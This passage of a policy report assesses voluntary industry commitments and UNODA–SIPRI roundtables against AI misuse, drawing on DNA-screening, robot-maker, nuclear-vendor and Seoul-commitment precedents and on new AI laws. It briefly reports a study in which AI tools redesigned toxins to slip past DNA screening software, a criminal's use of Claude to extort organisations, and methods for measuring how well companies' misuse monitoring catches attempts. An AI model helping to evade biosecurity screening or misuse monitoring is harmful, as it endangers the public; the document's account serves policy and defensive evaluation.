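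The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2014 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2014) describes the second conference, which was about biosecurity. Later conferences concentrated on export controls. The titles of the 2015, 2017 and 2023 conferences all included the phrase "recommendations for effective approaches", and the process does produce recommendations. Companies tell governments which controls work in practice, but they don't sign anything themselves. The United Nations' *Information Note* (2023) lists officials from 21 countries at the 2023 conference, including China, India and the United States.

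It is difficult to trace any country's rules to something a company said in Wiesbaden. Still, the arrangement has a clear advantage over the AI roundtables, because governments already have a legal duty under the resolution and so have a reason to use the advice. In May 2023 Germany began a similar process for universities, the Erlangen Initiative. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, describes it as informal. UNODA helps with both and could, without a new EU mandate, add a session on AI models that might help terrorists develop weapons.

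### Screening DNA orders

Like AI developers, companies that make DNA to order receive requests over the internet and have to decide whether they are dangerous. In 2009 five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. Members compare each genetic sequence ordered with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer's identity and keep records. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the market.

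Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. In 2024 the US government tried to reduce this advantage by requiring federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

The protocol has serious gaps. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team had warned the software's makers before publishing, and after an update the programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The suppliers already had a shared system in which to apply the fix.

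Scientists who use AI to design proteins drafted a set of commitments after a meeting at the University of Washington in October 2023 and published them in March 2024. More than 170 people eventually signed. They promised to assess the risks of their AI tools and to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, which helps those suppliers.

The scientists signed as individuals, so the promises do not bind their employers, and nobody publishes figures on compliance. The promise about DNA is still a good one because it is easy to follow, invoices would show whether a laboratory had kept it, and it gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen.

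### The pledge by robot makers

The robot makers' pledge of October 2022 came from the companies themselves. Besides Boston Dynamics, the signatories included China's Unitree, whose cheap four-legged robots sell around the world. The six companies also said they would review customers' intended uses where possible. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence.

The pledge has not kept weapons off the signatories' products. In 2023, US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a Unitree robot. The following year, Chinese soldiers displayed a rifle on a robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model, and Unitree said it did not sell to the military. Neither case proves that Unitree broke the pledge, which covers only what the makers do themselves. Ghost Robotics, an American company that supplies armed forces, never signed, and a partner had already shown one of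 its robots with a rifle in 2021.

### The Seoul commitments

Just before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how it tests for and handles severe risks. The framework was to set out what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models' risks below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

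Nobody can enforce the promises companies signed in Seoul. At the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline for publishing frameworks, the evaluator METR listed 12 companies that had done so, or 60 per cent of the signatories. The list included none of the three Chinese signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed in Seoul, but in December 2024 they were among 17 Chinese companies that made separate safety commitments through a national industry alliance.

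Some companies that published a framework were slow to follow through. xAI released a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline for completing it and published the final version that August. The same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without full details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments. Boulanin and colleagues found major companies inconsistent in their efforts and "unevenly transparent" about how they manage risks.

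The promise to hold back a dangerous model has proved the hardest to keep. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, arguing that one company's pause would do little good if others carried on. Both companies were responding to the collective action problem that Boulanin and colleagues describe. They may have stayed within the wording of the Seoul text, which lets each company set its own thresholds and revise its framework.

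The frameworks have still affected some decisions. For example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under its framework. Several governments have also begun to turn part of this voluntary promise into law by requiring frameworks from the largest developers.

### Which conditions helped

Having few suppliers made agreement possible. Eleven companies could draft a code for reactors, and five covered much of the DNA market. The developers of the most advanced AI models are also few enough to meet in one room. But a new reactor company needs years of engineering work and usually a government's support, while a new AI company can start from an open-weight model that somebody else has released. An agreement among the leading developers would therefore need a way to add members quickly. SNPTC's case shows that inviting a company to observe does not guarantee that it will join.

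Outsiders can more easily see whether companies keep their promises when there is a physical product. Inspectors can visit a chemical plant, and anyone can photograph a gun on a robot. An AI model gives outsiders less to inspect, and the most important evidence is usually in the company's own records. Outsiders have the best chance of checking where AI leads to something physical, such as a DNA order, because a biologist who uses a model to design a dangerous protein still has to get the DNA.

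The prospect of a treaty gave chemical companies a reason to spend years on technical details. No treaty on the misuse of civilian AI is close, but national and regional laws can have a similar effect. AI companies helped draft the EU's code of practice knowing that the AI Act would apply to them whether or not they took part. A convener is more likely to get useful proposals from companies if a government has already said it will legislate.

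Customers can reward careful companies but do not always want to. Eco-Business' *Nuclear plant manufacturers developed Principles of Conduct* reported that people at the manufacturers expected the Principles to help sales. That was plausible while buyers were worried about safety, though Russia could offer generous state finance for political reasons. Hospitals and banks may similarly prefer a well-tested AI model, but the US defence department blacklisted Anthropic over the company's restrictions.

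The chemical industry had another advantage that AI companies lack. By 1978 American producers had stopped making chemical weapons, so they could support a ban and keep selling everything else. An AI developer cannot separate the harmful part of its business as easily, because the knowledge of biology that might help an attacker also helps drug companies, which are paying customers.

### Is AI too different?

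*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt the comparison with older weapons. Three of them come from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison and are the familiar obstacles to an AI treaty: private companies lead the work, the product is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

Verification is an even bigger difficulty. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say that nobody has a comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. They are writing about military AI, but an inspector would have the same trouble with a civilian chatbot. If they are right, nobody could confirm that companies were keeping their promises about safe models.

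The chemical treaty offers a partial answer, because it dealt with several of the same problems. Private companies ran the industry, and the United States alone had about 20,000 chemical plants. Ordinary commercial equipment can produce chemical weapons, unlike nuclear weapons. Chemists also keep inventing new compounds, so the treaty bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose instead of relying on a fixed list, which means it covers agents that nobody has made yet.

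Chemical inspectors compare what a plant has been making with what it declared, so they do not have to predict what it will do. Outsiders could check an AI company in much the same way, by asking whether it ran the tests it had promised, which safeguards were active and how quickly staff responded to a warning. METR's review of unpublished passages in an Anthropic report shows that they can do some of this work when a company cooperates.

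The older cases are therefore a reasonable guide to what hosted AI services, DNA suppliers and robot makers could promise. For open-weight models, they apply only to decisions the developer makes before release, because copies of a model, unlike a shipment of chemicals, do not run out.

### What to ask companies to sign

A convener whose mandate allows commitments should ask for a few promises that an outsider can check. The examples below are illustrations.

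| Vague promise | Promise that somebody can check |
|---|---|
| We take biological misuse seriously | Before each major release, we will publish the dates of our biological tests and the name of an outside reviewer |
| We screen customers where appropriate | From 1 March, users of our protein-design tool must prove their identity, and we will publish how many we refuse each year |
| We respond quickly to warnings | We will answer reports of dangerous flaws within three working days |
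| We may update this policy | We will announce any weaker safeguard 60 days before it takes effect and explain the reason |

To stay within competition law, each company should apply the promises independently. Under the reactor exporters' text, for example, each vendor makes its own judgement about a customer's compensation laws.

The convener also needs to decide who will run the process after the signing. The reactor Principles depended on Carnegie, and the vendors did not take over as planned. A small secretariat funded for at least five years could hold an annual review and publish a table showing which promises each company had kept. Companies would probably resist the table, but without it a review meeting can easily become an exchange of presentations, as the one in Toronto largely did.

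The discussion that leads to the text can stay confidential, but the names of the companies that sign it have to be public.

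## Judging whether a roundtable reduced misuse

Showing that a meeting took place is much easier than showing that it stopped anybody from misusing AI. An evaluator can take four steps towards finding out whether it did.

| Step | Evidence to look for | Where it usually runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activities held | Dates, agendas, and numbers of participants by region and type of organisation | Attendance does not show that anyone learned anything |
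| 2. Documents produced | The texts, and records of who used them in courses, staff training or policies | Organisers count publications but rarely follow up with readers |
| 3. Changes in what firms do | Dated versions of company policies, internal records and interviews | Companies keep the records private, and other pressures could explain the change |
| 4. Changes in misuse | Attempts, successes and harm, counted the same way before and after | Nobody can count the misuse that companies fail to notice |

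A company may act on a conversation without reading any report, so a weak result at step 2 does not rule out success at step 3. But if no company did anything differently because of a roundtable, the roundtable is very unlikely to have reduced misuse.

### Planned and delivered activities

The UNODA–SIPRI series does well on the first step. The table compares the 2022 plan with the activities Boulanin and colleagues reported in November 2025.

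| Activity | Planned | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Private sector roundtables | Up to 6 | 6 |
| Multi-stakeholder dialogues | Up to 9, of which 2 public | 7, plus 2 public panels |
| Workshops | 4 regional and 1 international | 5 for graduate students |
| Roundtables with professors | No separate target | 4 |
| Experts consulted | No target | More than 200 |

The two public panels are probably the two public dialogues in the plan, since seven and two make nine. UNODA listed its event on lessons from biotechnology as a "Public Multi-stakeholder Dialogue". This appears to be the 90-minute webinar that SIPRI hosted on 24 April 2024. The second could be the panel that SIPRI helped to organise at New York University in May 2025, or the side event at the UN in October 2024. Neither organiser has said which one it counted.

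The number of workshops matches the plan, but their design seems to have changed. Each regional workshop was meant to pair an EU university with one from elsewhere, but UNODA named only partners in Sweden, Estonia, Portugal and Belgium for the first four. The students were much more international, and the 24 in Malmö came from 17 countries. Holding some workshops in other regions might have eased the visa problems that later delayed the project.

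The tally is also slightly early, because UNODA still had its extra event in the Global South to organise.

The plan allowed for "up to six" roundtables, so the organisers could have met it by holding two. High numbers can also be misleading. The European Commission lists an evaluation of an EU outreach project in Indonesia that held 436 events for almost 280,000 participants. The evaluators found the project broadly effective at widening outreach, but criticised its weak monitoring and heavy reliance on paid views.

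### Who used the documents

UNODA and SIPRI published the handbook, podcasts, blog posts and final report that the mandate required. To complete the second step, an evaluator would need to know how many professors teach from the handbook, or whether any company uses it to train staff. UNODA presented the project to more than 200 people at the AI for Good summit in July 2025, but that is a measure of promotion rather than use.

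Some of the European External Action Service's goals could serve as better tests. It hoped for a network of teachers and students who would promote the materials and offer technical help to UN talks, such as those on autonomous weapons. It also wanted the dialogues to explore whether a group of experts could keep meeting without outside support. An evaluator could ask the 60 students who attended the first three workshops whether they have promoted the materials or offered such help, and ask the experts whether they still meet.

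UNODA and SIPRI have not published results from the surveys they were to run before and after the workshops. There is no public evaluation of the series as a whole, and no known company policy credits it. The organisers' quarterly reports to the Council might contain such evidence, but they are not public.

The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services' *Evaluation of the Office of Disarmament Affairs* (2019) found that UNODA delivered most of its planned work but knew only some of the results, partly because it had long failed to monitor them systematically. The funder, the European Commission, said in a review of its foreign and security policy spending that it was too early to judge the impact of its recent projects, including 31 on non-proliferation and disarmament in 2022. That was reasonable at the time, but it is a weak reason not to assess a three-year project after it has finished.

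### The attribution problem

The third step is to identify what companies did because of the meetings, by comparing their behaviour with what they would have done anyway. The order of events makes this comparison difficult.

| Date | UNODA–SIPRI series | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | | Boston Dynamics and five other firms pledge not to arm robots |
| November 2022 | The Council approves the project | |
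| September 2023 | First dialogue, on 13–14 September | Anthropic publishes its first safety framework on 19 September |
| December 2023 | | OpenAI publishes its framework |
| May 2024 | | Google DeepMind publishes its framework, and companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| February 2025 | | Amazon and Microsoft publish frameworks by the Seoul deadline |
| Spring 2025 | Closed sessions with major AI companies | OpenAI revises its framework |
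| July 2025 | Handbook published | The EU's code of practice appears |
| August 2025 | | EU duties on general-purpose models begin |
| September 2025 | | California adopts SB 53 |

The organisers named six companies. Five develop general-purpose AI models, and all five had published a safety framework before the spring 2025 sessions. The sixth, Boston Dynamics, had made its pledge before the project began. The sessions therefore cannot explain why these companies adopted their main public policies on misuse. They could only have influenced later revisions or unpublished procedures.

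The five companies had other reasons to act. Once Anthropic had a framework, its competitors looked careless without one. The Seoul commitments set a deadline, and EU and California legislators were working on rules to require such frameworks. A company that attended a roundtable during this period would probably have improved its policy without it.

An evaluator could easily give the roundtables too much credit for a change in company policy. On 22 September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework. The EU's code of practice, which Google had signed, already listed harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, and it is a much simpler explanation than the roundtables. The roundtables may still have helped a little, since political misuse had been the greatest worry in the organisers' expert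 poll, Google DeepMind was among the companies they consulted, and UNODA spoke at a robotics session that the company co-hosted that same week.

Comparing participants with other companies helps, provided the evaluator looks at both groups before and after the roundtable. Suppose that four of ten participating firms checked their customers' identities before a roundtable, and seven did a year later. Among ten similar firms that did not attend, the number rose from two to five. More of the participants were checking identities by the end, but the number rose by three in both groups, so there is no sign that the roundtable made a difference.

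### What a convincing trace would look like

A better case follows one idea from the meeting into a company's work. The invented firm that sells software for farm drones could provide this evidence:

1. On 1 March, before the roundtable, the firm gives the organisers its sales procedure. It contains no check on resellers.
2. On 10 March, an export-control specialist explains how buyers use resellers to hide their identity. The organisers record the advice, but not who was present.
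3. On 14 March, the firm's manager emails a colleague, mentions the advice and proposes a new rule.
4. On 2 April, the firm starts to require resellers to name the final customer. No new law, customer demand or incident explains the timing.
5. By December, staff have applied the rule to 40 orders and refused two.
6. An outside evaluator sees the email and both versions of the procedure, and the firm agrees to a public summary.

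The third item matters most, because it links the meeting to the decision and dates from before anyone had a reason to please the organisers. If the firm credits the roundtable only a year later, in answer to a questionnaire, it may be doing so out of politeness. The evaluator should also ask what advice the firm rejected, since its praise for the roundtable is more believable if it can also describe bad advice it heard there.

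Some cases outside the series come close to this standard, such as the Microsoft-led team's warning to the makers of DNA screening software. The warning was specific, it led to the update, and anyone can see how the result changed. Roundtables rarely produce results that are this easy to trace, partly because they deal with general procedures rather than a single flaw.

An evaluator can trace a roundtable's effects even if the discussions were confidential. The convener can ask companies at the start for permission to contact them after six and twelve months, and let each one decide whether to be named. Funding is a more practical obstacle. If the project ends soon after its last meeting, nobody will be left to contact the companies, so the budget should include funding for an evaluator for at least another year.

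### Counting misuse

Even a well-documented change in a company's procedures might not reduce misuse. The two buyers the drone firm refused may have bought similar software elsewhere, or may have been honest farmers with poor paperwork.

Companies' own figures on misuse are hard to interpret because better monitoring finds more cases. Suppose people try to misuse a model 1,000 times in one year and the company notices 10 per cent of the attempts. It records 100 cases. After a roundtable it improves its monitoring, and the next year it notices 30 per cent of 800 attempts and records 240. Attempts have fallen by a fifth, but the published figure has more than doubled.

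The company can correct for this by planting fake attempts and seeing how many its monitoring catches. If it catches 15 of 50, the detection rate is about 30 per cent, and dividing 240 by 0.3 gives an estimate of 800 attempts. But with only 50 fakes, the true rate could plausibly lie between 19 and 44 per cent, which puts the number of attempts between about 550 and 1,260. The company still could not tell whether misuse had fallen from 1,000. To do so, it would need to use several hundred realistic fakes and to have run the same test in the first year.

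Counting incidents hardly helps with the worst kinds of misuse, because there may be no biological attack using AI in the year before a roundtable or the year after, whatever the participants did. An evaluator has to rely on step 3 instead and check whether the new safeguards work in tests. Fraud and fake recordings are common enough to count, but the numbers also depend on elections, the price of software and what criminals find profitable, so it would be unreasonable to expect six online meetings to change them noticeably.

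According to public evidence, the series carried out its activities and produced its documents. Nobody has shown that it changed a company's behaviour, and its effect on misuse is unknown. This doesn't mean the series failed, because nobody appears to have collected the information needed to assess these effects.

### Criticisms of dialogue

Some critics think that governments hold meetings with companies because this is easier than regulating them. The UNODA–SIPRI series is an obvious target because of its clause against new standards. But the EU, its main funder, adopted the AI Act while paying for the series, so it did not treat talk as a substitute for law. In some places there may have been no alternative to talk, as the United States was using the UN to reject international oversight of AI by September 2025. The objection would be much stronger if a government had cited the roundtables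 as a reason to delay a rule, but there is no sign that any did.

Companies may also shape what the organisers study, though EU governments approved the four roundtable topics before any company attended, and five of the six members of the project's advisory board were university professors. Companies can influence a report a good deal by deciding which facts to make public, and Boulanin and colleagues describe the briefs of the Frontier Model Forum as an important source for their account of company safeguards. Company influence is therefore a fair criticism of the report's evidence, but less so of its conclusions, which rejected the companies' case for regulating themselves.

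Philanthropic funders have influence, as companies do. By some accounts, they gave between $110 million and $130 million in 2024 for work on speculative catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Critics say this funding draws researchers away from present harms such as algorithmic bias. A convener should therefore publish who funded the outside experts as well as which companies took part.

A harder problem is that only careful firms accept the invitation. Organisers then spend their time with the people who need them least, and comparing attendees with absent firms makes the roundtable look more effective than it was. The usual reply is that careful firms pass good practice on to suppliers and competitors. This may happen through bodies like the Frontier Model Forum, but good practice is unlikely to reach a small company that belongs to no association and has never heard of the organisers.

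Conveners can measure a roundtable's effect on firms that want to attend. If 24 small firms apply, the conveners can draw lots to invite 12 to a session in March and the other 12 to one in October, then compare the two groups in September, before the second group attends. All 24 wanted to attend, so willingness cannot explain a difference. The groups would be small, however, so several conveners would have to pool their results to learn much. If seven firms in the first group and only three in the second had adopted a new check, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the first group's favour about one time in nine. This method suits small firms better than the leading AI developers, which are too few and too different from each other.

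Some companies have also dropped commitments under pressure, including parts of their safety frameworks. Boulanin and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom", and say that Meta and YouTube loosened restrictions on their AI systems in 2025. But only one of the three articles they cite, on what Meta's chatbots could say to children, is about an AI model's limits. The other two are about social media, and report the end of Meta's fact-checking programme and YouTube's rules for moderating videos. The general worry is still sound, but a confidential roundtable can do little about it, so the answer has to come from the law.

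### What the law now requires

Since 2025, the EU and three US states have made some of what companies used to promise a legal duty. The details of the New York law below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those of the Illinois law also draw on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Incident reports | Start |
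|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect models from theft | Without undue delay | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; protect whistleblowers | Within 15 days | January 2026 |
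| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework | Within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other states, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Required | January 2027 |

The EU law goes furthest, because it regulates what developers do about risk as well as what they publish. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model, even an open-weight one, must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and must assess and reduce the risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these requirements for four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The first three were also the main subjects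 of the roundtables.

The Act's duties for general-purpose AI are binding, and Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In SIPRI's November 2025 report, Boulanin and colleagues treat the requirements that the Act places on general-purpose AI through the code as voluntary and free of financial sanctions, which is true of the code but not of these duties. The Commission could not yet impose the fines when the report came out, which may explain the wording, but it has been able to since August 2026.

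The mistake affects the report's account of the dispute over weapons testing. The EU had already put a duty to test the most powerful models into the Act in 2024, and the later dispute was about how the code should spell out that duty. Europe is therefore closer to the report's proposed minimum standards than its readers would think.

California took a lighter approach with SB 53, which lets each large developer decide which risks it will tolerate. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer does not follow its own framework. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore still lets a company weaken its promises, for example by doing fewer biological tests, as long as it discloses and explains the change.

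New York's main addition is a three-day deadline for developers to report a critical safety incident. Fines there reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's audits could be more useful for judging a roundtable, because an independent auditor will examine the company from the inside every year, which neither California nor New York requires. If auditors publish enough detail, an evaluator could see whether a company applied a measure it had discussed with arms-control experts.

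The laws will also provide some figures on incidents. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it receives, without naming the companies. The summary will leave out most of the misuse in this field because SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It would probably not include the extortion of 17 organisations by a criminal using Claude, or the fake recording in Slovakia.

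Legal duties make it even harder to tell whether a roundtable changed what the largest developers do. If one of them publishes a better framework in 2027, the obvious explanation will be that four jurisdictions required it. An evaluator should look for changes that no law required, such as a large company sharing its customer checks with small ones. Changes at small firms are better evidence, because the three state laws exempt these firms, the strictest EU duties apply only to the most powerful models, and small firms have few other reasons to think about weapons. If a software company with 12 employees starts to question odd orders a month after a roundtable, the roundtable may well be the reason.
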